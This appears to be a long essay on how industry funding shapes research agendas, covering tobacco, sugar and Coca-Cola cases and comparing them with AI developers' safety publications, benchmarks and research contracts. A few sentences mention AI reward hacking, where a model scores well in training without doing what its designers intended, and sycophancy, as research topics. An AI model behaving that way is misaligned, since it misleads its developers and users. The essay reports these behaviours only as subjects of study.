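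The model lists methods but doesn't show how common they are. Legg and colleagues searched for literature about corporate influence on science, so they would seldom have found companies that funded studies against their own interests and published the results. Lawsuits also affect the comparison between industries. Legg and colleagues found all 19 narrower strategies in tobacco and only ten in gambling, but courts have released far more documents from tobacco companies.

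*Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs* (Legg, Clift and Gilmore, 2023) looked for the seven kinds of research that are safe for a company to fund. Philip Morris International began funding the foundation in 2017. The researchers collected more than 700 items over four years and found all seven kinds.

| Kind of safe research | Example from work the foundation funded |
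|---|---|
| Suggests other causes of the harm | An article explained smoking by learnt behaviour, genetics, social factors and nicotine dependence, and left out what tobacco companies do. |
| Treats the harm as the individual's problem | A survey asked smokers about their habits and motives, and not about advertising or packaging. |
| Studies how to make use less harmful, not how to reduce it | Articles promoted snus, heated tobacco and e-cigarettes over other tobacco control measures. |
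| Looks for benefits of the product | Articles described nicotine as good for thinking and mental health. |
| Offers products as the solution | Articles recommended e-cigarettes, stop-smoking medicines and phone apps. |
| Suggests that regulation is undesirable | Articles argued that pack warnings do little and that high prices hurt poor smokers. |
| Presents the industry as part of the solution | One article suggested that tobacco companies could help to fund research on quitting. |

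The result is not very surprising, because the foundation's funding depended on its studying "tobacco harm reduction". The categories are also very broad, and some of the claims in them may be true. For example, high cigarette prices do take more from poor smokers who don't quit. Both the public and a company with a less harmful product have good reason to want that product studied.

Nearly all AI safety research would count as research on making use less harmful, since hardly any of it tries to get people to use models less. Both sincere and insincere companies fund commercially safe research, so finding some in a programme is weak evidence of the company's sincerity. An assessor needs to know whether the company has funded any other kind.

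### The sugar industry and tooth decay

In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began to plan a programme to eradicate tooth decay within a decade. This was awkward for sugar producers, who knew that sugar damaged teeth. Their Sugar Research Foundation had accepted in its 1950 annual report that there was evidence for this, and had stated that its dental research aimed to control decay "by methods other than restricting carbohydrate intake".

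*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) traces what the industry did next, using 319 documents from the papers of Roger Adams, a chemist who had served on the foundation's scientific advisory board.

An assessor usually has to draw up the list of possible research, but here the institute's advisory council did so in October 1967. It named three areas: making the bacteria in the mouth less harmful, delivering fluoride, and changing what people ate. The sugar industry had most to fear from research on diet. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, had been developing an animal test to rank foods by how much tooth decay they caused, and foods containing sucrose, or table sugar, were likely to rank near the top.

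Between 1967 and 1970 the industry instead gave $12,000 to Project 269, which was trying to develop a vaccine against tooth decay and an enzyme to break up dental plaque. Chocolate and confectionery makers provided most of the project's budget of $120,000 a year. According to a 1968 newspaper report, one idea was to mix the enzyme with sugar and sprinkle it on desserts.

In October 1969 the foundation, by then called the International Sugar Research Foundation, held an expert meeting on tooth decay research. Eight of the nine members of the committee choosing the institute's priorities took part. The ninth was Robert Fitzgerald, whose research had identified sucrose as the main cause of one type of cavity. The panel recommended studying which foods caused decay. The foundation's summary recorded this recommendation but left it out of the list of major approaches.

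The foundation then sent the institute a report on research priorities. The institute's first call for proposals, published in 1971, incorporated 78 per cent of that report. Of the call's 274 lines on research priorities, 110 (40 per cent) copied or closely paraphrased the industry's text. The call did not mention a test for ranking foods, although participants at the institute's own workshop in March 1970 had discussed twelve ways of making one and none had argued against it.

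These figures may exaggerate the industry's influence. In September 1969, before the panel met, the institute's scientific director, Richard Greulich, told a sugar industry symposium that eliminating sucrose was "not practical as a public health measure". The institute's experts also sat on the industry's panel, so some of the ideas in the industry's report may have come from them. Kearns and colleagues relied on one collection of industry papers and couldn't interview the people involved. They don't know why the institute thought it impractical to reduce sugar consumption.

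Some of the research was useful. Dental sealants and fluoride applied to the teeth both worked. Tooth decay in American children fell by more than 30 per cent between the early 1970s and 1980, though 64 per cent of children still had some. The plaque enzyme failed in human trials, and the institute gave up on adding phosphates to food.

In 1978 the US Federal Trade Commission proposed restricting advertisements to children for foods that caused tooth decay. The proposal failed largely because of lobbying, but the missing research also hurt it, because there was still no standard test of which foods these were. Basil Bibby, who had sat on both the institute's committee and the industry's panel, recalled in 1990 that the institute had approved only "one or two small research grants" on the subject. Hardly anyone had the money to produce a ranking of foods, so the industry did not have to suppress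 an unwelcome one.

### How honest researchers can mislead a field

Nobody has shown that the scientists on the dental committee were dishonest. Nor, probably, were all the scientists in the tobacco lawyers' special projects.

The philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017) that a company can distort science without corrupting any scientist. The scientists in their model report honestly but use different methods, some of which are more likely than others to give the result a company wants. The company funds the scientists whose methods suit it, which lets them produce more results. This gives them more influence over the next generation of scientists, so their methods spread. Rewarding scientists on merit makes the problem worse, because the funded scientists have published more.

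One historical example is research on drugs for irregular heartbeats. Researchers could judge these drugs by whether they suppressed the irregular beats or whether patients lived longer. The first method was quicker and made the drugs look good, and drug companies funded researchers who used it. In a large trial in the late 1980s that measured deaths, patients taking either of two such drugs died more often than patients taking a placebo.

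Suppose a product is harmful and twenty laboratories study it. Ten use a method that finds the harm 80 per cent of the time, and ten use one that finds it 20 per cent of the time. The laboratories publish all their results. At first, half of the studies find the harm.

The manufacturer funds all twenty laboratories, but renews only the grants of those that found no harm. On average, two laboratories with the more sensitive method will have missed the harm, along with eight of those with the less sensitive one. In the next round the share of studies that find the harm is

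(2 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) ÷ 10 = 0.32.

The harm has not changed, but only 32 per cent of studies now find it. If the manufacturer applies the same rule again, the figure falls to about 24 per cent. This is one way a funding effect (the tendency of industry-funded studies to favour the funder) can arise without misconduct.

The trick works only if the laboratories differ in lasting ways. If all twenty had used methods with a 50 per cent chance of finding the harm, the laboratories left after the company dropped those that found it would still have a 50 per cent chance of finding it in the next round. The manufacturer doesn't have to know which method is better, or even that there are two methods. Its managers may sincerely believe that laboratories reporting harm are careless. An investigator who audited each laboratory would find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, the investigator would have to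 compare the grants that the company renewed with those that it let lapse.

A company can also mislead people without choosing whom to fund. In *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2020), James Weatherall, Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner simulated scientists trying to find out which of two options was better. The scientists ran experiments, shared the results and revised their beliefs. Policymakers ran no experiments and learned from some of the scientists and from a propagandist.

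The propagandist could run many studies and publish only those that supported its position, or it could run none and publicise the independent studies that had by chance pointed to the wrong answer. Either method could leave policymakers confident of that answer while scientists settled on the right one.

Small studies helped the propagandist because they give misleading results more often. If a treatment works for 60 per cent of patients, there is about a 17 per cent chance that it will work for fewer than half the patients in a study of ten. In a study of 100, the chance is about 2 per cent. A company that wants misleading results therefore has reason to prefer many small studies to a few large ones, even if it reports each one accurately.

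These models show that a company could distort a field of honest researchers, but not how often companies do. Real scientists also argue about methods, and may notice that one laboratory never finds anything. Still, the models show that a programme can be dishonest even when its researchers are honest.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers employ many of their safety researchers directly, so their staff's publications are the most visible record of their research agenda. *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed, Das and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 6 million scientific articles and 32 million patent citations to see how much companies contribute to responsible AI research, meaning work on the ethical, social and legal aspects of AI. According to the January 2026 revision, 34.5 per cent of 519 AI firms published any such research between 2010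 and 2022. The paper also found that companies covered a narrower range of topics than universities did, and that patents rarely cited this research.

The low share of firms that publish this research is limited evidence of ethics-washing, because many of the others may never have advertised a commitment to ethics. Patents are an imperfect measure of whether companies use the research, since a company can delay a launch because of a paper without citing it in a patent. The narrow range of topics is more relevant because it concerns companies that do publish.

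Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked more closely at the leading developers. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. Of these, 1,178 were about safety and reliability. The team credited each institution with a fraction of a paper according to its share of the authors, which reduced the totals to 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers.

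Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight topics that matter once a product is in use. Only 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers covered any of these topics. Comparing the two groups topic by topic is more useful. The rates below are the reported counts for each topic divided by each group's total output.

| Topic | University papers per 1,000 (number) | Company papers per 1,000 (number) |
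|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 (53) | 6 (9) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 15 (53) | 5 (8) |
| Finance | 10 (36) | 6 (9) |
| Accuracy, including false statements and coding errors | 8 (28) | 16 (24) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 4 (16) | 4 (6) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 (16) | 3 (5) |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 4 (15) | 5 (7) |
| Copyright | 1 (3) | 1 (2) |

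Relative to their output, the companies published about a third as much as the universities on misinformation and twice as much on accuracy. This fits a commercial explanation, since customers don't want a product that makes things up. But the universities neglected persuasion and addiction about as much as the companies did, even though they had no chatbot to sell. Many of the numbers are also so small that a few extra papers would change the comparison.

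The amount of safety work the companies do is some evidence in their favour. Work on safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of their papers, compared with 12 per cent at the universities. Other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind far more than that of any of the universities.

Strauss and colleagues also give some credit to individual companies. Anthropic had studied sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear, and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted. Google DeepMind had examined how AI systems affect people and institutions, and Microsoft had published lessons from attacking its own products to find their weaknesses. OpenAI had done early work on the misuse of models already in use, though Strauss and colleagues think the company later moved towards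 existential risk and profitable uses.

They found no papers about users becoming addicted to AI or forming relationships with it, although lawsuits had already accused Character.AI of designing addictive chatbots that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They found only four papers from any institution on moderating and filtering the output of deployed systems. Research on bias and ethics came mainly from universities.

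The method misses some relevant work, such as any paper on "emotional dependence" that never used a word like "addictive." The sample leaves out system cards, xAI and the Chinese developers. It probably undercounts Meta's papers because nobody collected them from Meta's website. It ends in March 2025, so readers can't use it to judge what any of these companies study now.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the gaps partly to commercial incentives and partly to a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. If a company's leaders honestly think the greatest danger is a model that escapes human control, they will put alignment first and give other subjects less money. When a company neglects a harm out of conviction, the gap reflects a disagreement about priorities.

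This explanation is less convincing for risks that the companies have named themselves. Strauss and colleagues list persuasion, misinformation and reward hacking among the areas that AI companies consider most dangerous, and companies acknowledge in their system cards that models can persuade people. Six company papers in five years is not many for a group of topics that includes two of these three areas.

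### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can choose a good question and still choose a convenient way to measure the answer. Ren and colleagues, who gave "safetywashing" its technical meaning, tested for this in 2024 by checking whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything different from general ability.

The researchers first needed a single capability score for each model. They took 26 chat models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, put them on a common scale, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation, so they used it as the capability score. They then checked whether ranking the models by capability gave the same order as ranking them by safety. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no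 relation, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Safety benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Better answers about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Better recognition of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Fewer common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Answers closer to what people prefer | 0.79 |
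| Discrim-Eval | More equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | More resistance to prompts written to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Less repetition of the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Less knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks closely tracked capability, so a developer could raise them simply by training a larger model. On sycophancy and weapons knowledge, more capable models did worse, so improving would take deliberate effort.

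The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70 per cent of the time when it claims 70 per cent confidence. The Brier score, a common measure, adds a penalty for bad calibration to a second penalty that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60 per cent confident and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is always 99 per cent confident and right 99 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second penalty, the chance of being right times the chance of being wrong, is 0.24 for the first model and about 0.01 for the second. The Brier score therefore makes the more accurate model appear much better calibrated.

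Ren and colleagues found that models' Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20. A company that reported the Brier score would publish a correct figure that mostly reflected its model's accuracy.

They blame public relations for some of this, but they also describe researchers who present capability work as safety to win grants, and papers that people count as safety research because a safety team wrote them. They criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of a bias test as a safety result, though the test's creators had included that part only for comparison and its correlation with capability was 0.77. The choice could have been careless, and one example doesn't establish a policy.

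The study is now mainly of historical interest because it used models from 2024 and earlier. Developers who can afford the most capable models can also usually afford more safety training, so a safety score might rise with capability partly because of that training. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of capability from that of safety training, even if the study is repeated with newer models.

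### Research that also helps sales

AI developers can reply that research useful to a product can still reduce risk. A model that invents fewer drug doses will harm fewer patients, whatever the company's motive for improving it. Sealants protected children's teeth even though the sugar industry welcomed research on them. On this view, it is perverse to give a company less credit because its safety work also pleases customers.

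The reply is right about risk. Ren and colleagues would answer that some of these improvements would have come anyway as models grew, and that the same growth gives them more dangerous knowledge. But waiting for that growth may take years, and people use the models in the meantime.

Such research is weak evidence of sincerity, though, because a company that cared only about sales would also pay for it. Work on sycophancy is better evidence, since users may like being flattered. Work on resistance to jailbreaks falls in between, because it protects the public but also spares the company bad press. The best evidence would be a study whose honest result might persuade people to use the product less, such as one on whether heavy users of a chatbot become dependent on it.

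Companies sometimes run such studies without publishing them, as Meta did with Project Mercury. Someone who judged Meta by its published papers would have concluded that it never studied whether people felt better without Facebook. They would have missed both the researchers' work and the company's decision not to publish it. Unpublished research may also be becoming more common in AI. Strauss and colleagues saw signs that the institutions they followed published less in 2024 than in 2023, with the steepest drop at Google DeepMind, possibly because it was holding back work that could help competitors.

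University researchers can fill some gaps in a company's research, but not those that depend on knowing how people use its product. Those gaps are more serious because only the developer has the full records of users' conversations and of its systems' failures. Academics who do get access to a company's data typically need its approval before they can publish.

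## What contracts let funders do to outside researchers

A company has less control over outside researchers than over its own staff, but how much less depends on the contract. Research contracts cover matters such as who keeps the data and how much notice the company must give before it stops paying. They rarely require a particular finding, but some of their terms let the company influence the results without giving an order.

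| Term | What a funder can do with it | Wording that protects the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the question | Pay only for safe research and leave the product's harms alone | Outside scientists choose, within a subject that includes those harms |
| Who owns the data | Take the data back, so that nobody can finish or check the study | The researchers keep the data and may publish from it |
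| Who may delay or veto a paper | Hold a paper until a vote or lawsuit is over, or bargain over its wording | The funder may comment by a fixed date, and the researchers may ignore the comments |
| Who may end the money | Stop a study when the early results look bad | The funder may stop only for reasons listed in the contract |
| Who must be named | Let paid research pass as independent | Every paper names the company, even if it paid through somebody else |

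The company may never have to use these powers. Researchers who know it can end their funding at two weeks' notice have a reason to avoid questions that might upset it, and outsiders won't hear about the questions they avoid.

There are also legitimate reasons for most of these terms. A company may need time to apply for a patent, or to check that a paper doesn't reveal customers' private details. An assessor therefore has to look at how far each power goes. For example, a patent application justifies delaying publication by a few months, but it doesn't justify blocking it altogether.

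### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

Philip Morris International launched the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World in September 2017 and pledged it $80 million a year for twelve years. According to BMJ's *The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* (2021), the company could do this because it was not a party to the litigation that had closed the industry's earlier research bodies, although its parent company was. The foundation's first president, Derek Yach, had once written that "academic naivete about tobacco companies' intentions is no longer excusable".

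On paper, the foundation was well protected. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, lists an independent research agenda, ownership of its data and freedom to publish. The data and publication terms are better than those most companies offer.

The weak point was the foundation's restriction to "tobacco harm reduction", which mostly means moving smokers to other nicotine products. Tobacco Tactics, a website about the tobacco industry that University of Bath researchers run, documents the foundation's finances and its links to the company on its page *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*. According to a companion page, the company could stop paying if the foundation changed its purpose. Grantees could publish whatever they found about e-cigarettes, but the foundation would have risked its income if it had switched to keeping people off nicotine altogether.

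*Philip Morris International-funded 'Foundation for a Smoke-Free World'* (van der Eijk, Bero and Malone, 2018) identifies several loopholes in the foundation's governing documents, mainly about conflicts of interest. It also criticises the company and Yach for privately settling the foundation's purpose and leadership before the foundation existed. By July 2018 the foundation had not published the letters from that period, its signed contracts or the company's business case for spending so much.

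The original agreement promised that the foundation would be free from the company's influence, "whether direct or indirect". In September 2020 the parties changed this to freedom from "improper influence" and added that nothing in the agreement stopped the foundation from exchanging information with the company. The change is defensible, because every funder talks to the people it funds and nobody could honestly promise to avoid all indirect influence. But it meant that someone had to decide which influence was improper, and outsiders could no longer treat a private conversation between the two as a breach.

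The new agreement also reduced the company's payments, from $45 million in 2020 to $17.5 million in 2022. The foundation had expected other donors, but none came. With one donor and a shrinking budget, it had good reason to keep that donor happy, whatever its bylaws prohibited.

The foundation's spending was odd for a scientific body. Legg, Peeters and colleagues (2019), in *The Philip Morris-funded Foundation for a Smoke-Free World*, examined its tax return for 2018. Out of $80 million, the foundation spent $7.59 million on communications, $7.03 million on staff and $6.46 million on research grants, and left $47.45 million unspent. This was its first full year, and it had approved another $19.2 million in grants. Public health groups were also urging scientists to refuse the money, which must have reduced its research spending. But the boycott does not explain the $5.22 million the foundation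 paid to one public relations firm, Ogilvy.

To find out what the foundation did under these terms, Legg and colleagues followed it from September 2017 to September 2021. They checked its website and its grantees' websites weekly, set up daily news alerts, and searched for its papers in a research database and on sites where scientists post work before peer review. They repeatedly read the roughly 700 items they found, compared them with one another and with outside evidence, and looked for 17 methods that other industries had used to influence science.

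Legg and colleagues found that the foundation had invited one of its grantees to review a paper it had funded, and the grantee praised the paper without disclosing the connection. A journal also published nine papers by the foundation's staff and grantees in a special issue whose two editors had financial links to the foundation. The publisher later attached a warning to all nine. Legg and colleagues do not claim that anyone meant to help the tobacco industry. They relied mainly on public documents, so they would probably have missed any private instructions.

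Much of this evidence comes from the same group at Bath, which receives money from Bloomberg Philanthropies, a funder of work to reduce smoking. The group is not neutral about tobacco companies, but the foundation itself posted both versions of its pledge agreement, so anyone can compare them.

In 2023 Philip Morris International ended its pledge to the foundation with a final payment of $122.5 million, bringing its total to $407 million. The foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking in 2024. According to Tobacco Tactics' *Global Action to End Smoking*, the foundation says it does not accept tobacco money, though its bylaws would allow it to. Its 2025 tax return shows that its income comes mostly from investments bought with the company's money, and that it had $115.4 million left. Cliff Douglas, a veteran of tobacco control who became president in 2023, told Asian Trader that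 "any scepticism around our independence can be laid to rest". The company can no longer threaten to stop paying, which gives his claim some support. The World Health Organization still refuses to work with the foundation.

### Ending a study without giving a reason

A funder has little need for a contractual veto over research if it can stop paying for it. In 1968 the Sugar Research Foundation, which also paid for the tooth decay research, began a study known as Project 259. W.F.R. Pover of the University of Birmingham compared ordinary rats with rats raised without gut bacteria. The foundation wanted to know whether the bacteria explained why sugar and starch seemed to affect blood fats differently.

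Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz (2017), in *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia*, used the sugar industry's internal documents to reconstruct a rat research project it had funded. An early experiment suggested that sugar-fed rats had less of a substance in their urine that inhibits the enzyme beta-glucuronidase. Other scientists had linked high levels of this enzyme to bladder cancer. In August 1970 Pover reported that triglycerides, a type of blood fat, fell sharply in germ-free rats on a high-sugar diet. This suggested that gut bacteria helped turn sugar into fat in ordinary rats. He needed twelve more weeks of funding to finish.

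In September John Hickson, the foundation's head of research, told sugar executives that the project's value was "nil". The foundation had paid $29,304 over 27 months and did not pay for the last twelve weeks. Kearns and colleagues found no published results.

The study did not show that sugar caused cancer, even in rats. The enzyme result was incidental and preliminary, and the surviving reports contain few details of the experiments. Late equipment had already delayed the project, which could make any funder impatient. Pover hoped to find other money. He may have failed, or he may have finished the work and been unable to publish it. But the foundation knew he had no other funder lined up, and it treated his results as real in its own reports. American law at the time required regulators to act against food additives that caused cancer in animals, and in October 1969 they had acted against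 cyclamates, artificial sweeteners that competed with sugar. It would help to know whether the foundation also abandoned late projects whose results it liked.

Research agreements gave Coca-Cola the power to end studies it funded. In 2016 the company stated that the researchers it funded had full control of their studies and that it had no right to prevent publication. Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) compared these principles with its contracts in *Always read the small print*. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know, which Ruskin co-directs, had sent 129 freedom of information requests to public bodies in five countries. The requests produced 87,013 pages but only five research agreements, with four universities in the United States and Canada.

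Coca-Cola's agreement with the University of South Carolina's research foundation let the company end a study of diet and body weight with 15 days' notice, without giving a reason. The company could also delay a paper by up to 120 days to protect a patent or other business interest. Another agreement, with Louisiana State University, covered a study of what people drink while exercising in the heat. If Coca-Cola ended that study early, the researchers had to return its data and hand over their unfinished work. They also needed the company's written approval to publish anything before their final report, although the contract stated that the company would not approve the content.

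Steele and colleagues found no evidence that Coca-Cola had used these powers to suppress a result. An official at South Carolina who knew the contracts wrote that "none of this is wrong or unusual", and he was probably right that other companies ask for similar terms. Coca-Cola replied, in Nutrition Insight's *Suppressing science?*, that the documents concerned research from before 2016. But the company had said on its website that the principles applied to research it had funded since 2010, so the contracts should have matched them.

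Coca-Cola offered John Sievenpiper of the University of Toronto a contract that would have let it approve or reject anything the university wrote about the grant. When he told the company that this was "very restrictive" for a supposedly unrestricted grant, it agreed to consult in good faith instead. This counts a little in Coca-Cola's favour, but a researcher with less confidence, or no lawyer, might have signed the first draft.

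### Reviewing and blocking papers

Five contracts are too few to show how common such terms are. The best count comes from drug and device trials, because ethics committees keep the plans, or protocols, that researchers submit for approval. *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined 647 protocols for randomised trials with industry involvement that six committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003.

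Of these protocols, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication. In 393 of them (86 per cent), the company could block a paper or at least review it first. Another 39 placed no constraints on the researchers, and the other 24 referred to separate documents that Kasenda and colleagues could not see.

These figures combine rights to comment with vetoes because the protocols were often too vague to tell them apart. A right to comment may be harmless, so the 86 per cent does not measure how often sponsors could block publication. But an earlier Danish study of 88 protocols, which Kasenda and colleagues cite, found that the sponsor could have prevented publication in half of them.

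The published papers seldom disclosed these terms. Kasenda and colleagues found journal articles for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of the articles did not mention the agreement. Twenty-five articles suggested that there were no constraints, but 18 of the matching protocols contained some. The trials are more than twenty years old, and journals may have become stricter since then, but the discrepancy is still a reason not to rely on a statement at the end of a paper that the funder had no role.

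### Hiding who paid

After newspapers criticised its funding of obesity research in 2015, Coca-Cola published lists of the experts and projects it had supported. Serôdio, McKee and Stuckler (2018), in *Coca-Cola*, checked the lists against funding statements in a large database of scientific papers. Using the company's own criteria, they found 331 papers by 907 authors. The lists named 218 people, but only 42 of them were among those 907 authors.

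That is less than 5 per cent of the authors, but the figure makes the lists look worse than they were, because a paper may have ten authors and only one grant holder, and nobody would expect a company to name all ten. A fairer measure is the share of papers with no listed author at all, which was 46 per cent, or 152 papers. Even by this more generous measure, Coca-Cola's disclosure was badly incomplete. The funded research mostly concerned nutrition and emphasised physical activity and "energy balance", an emphasis that suits a company selling sugary drinks.

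A company can also hide its funding by paying through a contractor. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) uses 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate to show that the affiliate paid for a study by Kyoto University academics of how people quit smoking between 2017 and 2019. The payments went through CMIC, a research contractor. According to the leaked emails, everyone involved knew where the money came from, and the tobacco company's staff suggested changes to the study's design.

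Braznell and colleagues found no published results and no public record of Philip Morris's role. Two of the academics later published a paper on heated tobacco, the company's main alternative to cigarettes. In it they declared funding from CMIC, a contractor that works for many drug companies, but did not mention Philip Morris.

### Technology companies' money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) is the best-known attempt to apply these lessons to AI, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Abdalla and Abdalla checked the personal websites of 267 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto to find out whether any of 14 technology companies, including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI, had ever given them a grant or award.

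| Professors | Funding known | Of these, funded by the companies | Funding unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 149 | 77 (52%) | 118 |
| Working on AI | 83 | 48 (58%) | 52 |
| With a paper on AI ethics since 2015 | 33 | 19 (58%) | 16 |

If student funding and past jobs count as well, the share of the ethics group with a financial link rises to 32 out of 33.

The true share of the ethics group with a direct grant could be anywhere from 39 to 71 per cent, depending on how many of the 16 whose funding is unknown had taken company money. The companies also funded professors who wrote about ethics at the same rate as other AI professors, which is at least as consistent with heavy spending on all kinds of AI research as with targeting critics. The figures count old awards the same as current grants, and the four universities are richer and better connected than most. Abdalla and Abdalla did not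 examine contracts, so their figures cannot show what the companies could do to researchers.

The comparison with tobacco annoyed people, and the New Statesman reported that academics at one conference rejected the paper as "conspiratorial". Abdalla and Abdalla chose the comparison partly because they could learn what to look for from the tobacco literature, and partly to exploit readers' "negative gut reaction" to tobacco money. They accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that harm from an algorithm is harder to demonstrate than a death from smoking. They also say they cannot prove that the companies intend to influence academics, because no lawsuit has released the documents that would settle the question.

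The critics are right that disgust at cigarettes is not evidence about computing. But Google itself has argued that money can bias research, when it questioned a campaign group's critical work on the ground that Oracle, a Google competitor, had paid for it.

### Meta's 2020 election studies

In 2020 Facebook, now Meta, agreed on unusually good terms to work with outside academics to study how its platforms affected that year's American presidential election. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*, the 17 academics established at the start that they would publish whatever they found, without interference from the company. They also took no money from Facebook. Joshua Tucker of New York University, who led the group with Natalie Jomini Stroud, told the reporter Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was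 "crucial to our independence".

The project also had an independent observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. He found flaws in the process but judged that Meta had mostly kept its promises, according to the university's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*. His judgment is evidence in Meta's favour. The election researchers had secured a right to publish, which Meta's own staff on Project Mercury lacked.

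The first four papers appeared in July 2023. According to Just Security, three found that changes to people's feeds did not significantly reduce political polarisation over three months around the election. One change, removing reshared posts, made people less well informed about politics. These results were fairly welcome to Meta, but the terms give no reason to distrust them.

The agreement did not cover what Meta could say about the papers. Nick Clegg, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence" that key features of the platforms alone caused harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press reported that some of the academics disagreed with Meta's account. A three-month test cannot rule out an effect that builds up over years, but people who read only Clegg's post might not have realised this.

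Michael Wagner called the work trustworthy but said it should not be a model for others. He described the arrangement as "independence by permission", a phrase he discussed in an interview with Tech Policy Press. The academics were free to publish, but they could do the work only because Meta had chosen to let them in. Even a contract that protects researchers throughout a project cannot oblige the company to agree to another one. No similar partnership studied the 2024 election, a gap criticized in a later Tech Policy Press article.

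### What AI developers offer outside researchers

AI developers mostly do not publish the contracts under which they fund outside work on safety and ethics. They announce the subject and often the amount, but outsiders generally cannot see who may delay a paper, who keeps the data or how easily the company can stop paying. This part of the test therefore cannot distinguish sincere developers from insincere ones for 2025 and 2026.

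Funding announcements show that companies influence which questions outside researchers study. Anthropic's fellowship programme pays outside researchers to spend several months on safety projects that fit the company's priorities, with its staff as mentors. The projects are usually meant to produce a public paper, which is a point in the programme's favour, but the company has a large say in the subject. In December 2025 OpenAI offered up to $2 million for research on AI and mental health, a subject developers had published very little about. Outsiders haven't seen the agreements that determine whether the researchers can publish unwelcome findings.

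Both companies have also given money to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute launched in 2025. The institute selects the projects, which makes it harder for a donor to turn down one it dislikes. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from government and carmakers, takes this separation further.

Besides money, developers provide the access to models and records that researchers need. A company that can withdraw this access has much the same power as one that can end a grant, even over academics who refuse its money. Abdalla and Abdalla wrote in 2021 that critical work was nearly impossible unless companies opened systems they treated as trade secrets.

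The closest thing to a public account of such contracts comes from educational technology. *Suggestions for guidance by academics who collaborate with digital companies* (Kucirkova, Cherner and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 15 years of work with such firms. It reports that companies often hire academics on short consultancy contracts that specify little beyond the hours and the work, while large corporations use long standard contracts that academics struggle to understand. Some companies withdraw without giving a reason, or keep collecting data in the hope of a better result. The evidence is the writers' own experience rather than a survey, and several of them have been paid consultants to the industry, but they have little reason to exaggerate their clients' faults.

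Proposed reforms would have contracts guarantee that researchers can publish negative results, limit how long data collection can last, and stop a company from ending a study to bury it. Steele and colleagues suggest that journals require authors to attach their funding agreements to their papers. An AI developer could publish its standard research contract now, with the sums and names removed. A developer that already lets the researchers it funds work freely would lose very little by doing so.

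## Whether the ethics or safety office can change a decision

The staff of an ethics or safety office usually have less protection from the company than outside researchers it funds under contract, because they work for the people whose plans they review. A company can hire good people for such an office, give it a page on the website and let it review every product without ever changing one as a result. Assessors therefore look for decisions that would have been different without the office.

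Biddle and colleagues call an ethics office symbolic if the company presents it as promoting ethics but it has no effect on the company's decisions. An office is not symbolic if it has organisational power, meaning it can make other units do what they would not otherwise do. They take this definition of power from the political scientist Robert Dahl.

### Where an office gets its power

The test rests on *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, which David Hickson and four colleagues published in 1971 to explain why some departments have more power than others. They argued that departments depend on one another, and that one becomes powerful when the others can't get on with their work unless it does its own. Three conditions have to hold:

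- The department copes with uncertainty for the rest of the organisation. It deals with something unpredictable so that others can plan.
- It is hard to replace. Nobody else inside the organisation, or for hire outside it, can easily do the same job.
- It is central. Its work connects with that of other departments, and the organisation's main work would quickly suffer if it stopped.

The sociologist Michel Crozier described in *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1964) how maintenance men in French state tobacco factories had far more power than their place in the hierarchy suggested. Almost everything there ran by rule, but the machines broke down unpredictably. Only the maintenance men could repair them, and production stopped until they did. They protected their power by keeping their knowledge to themselves.

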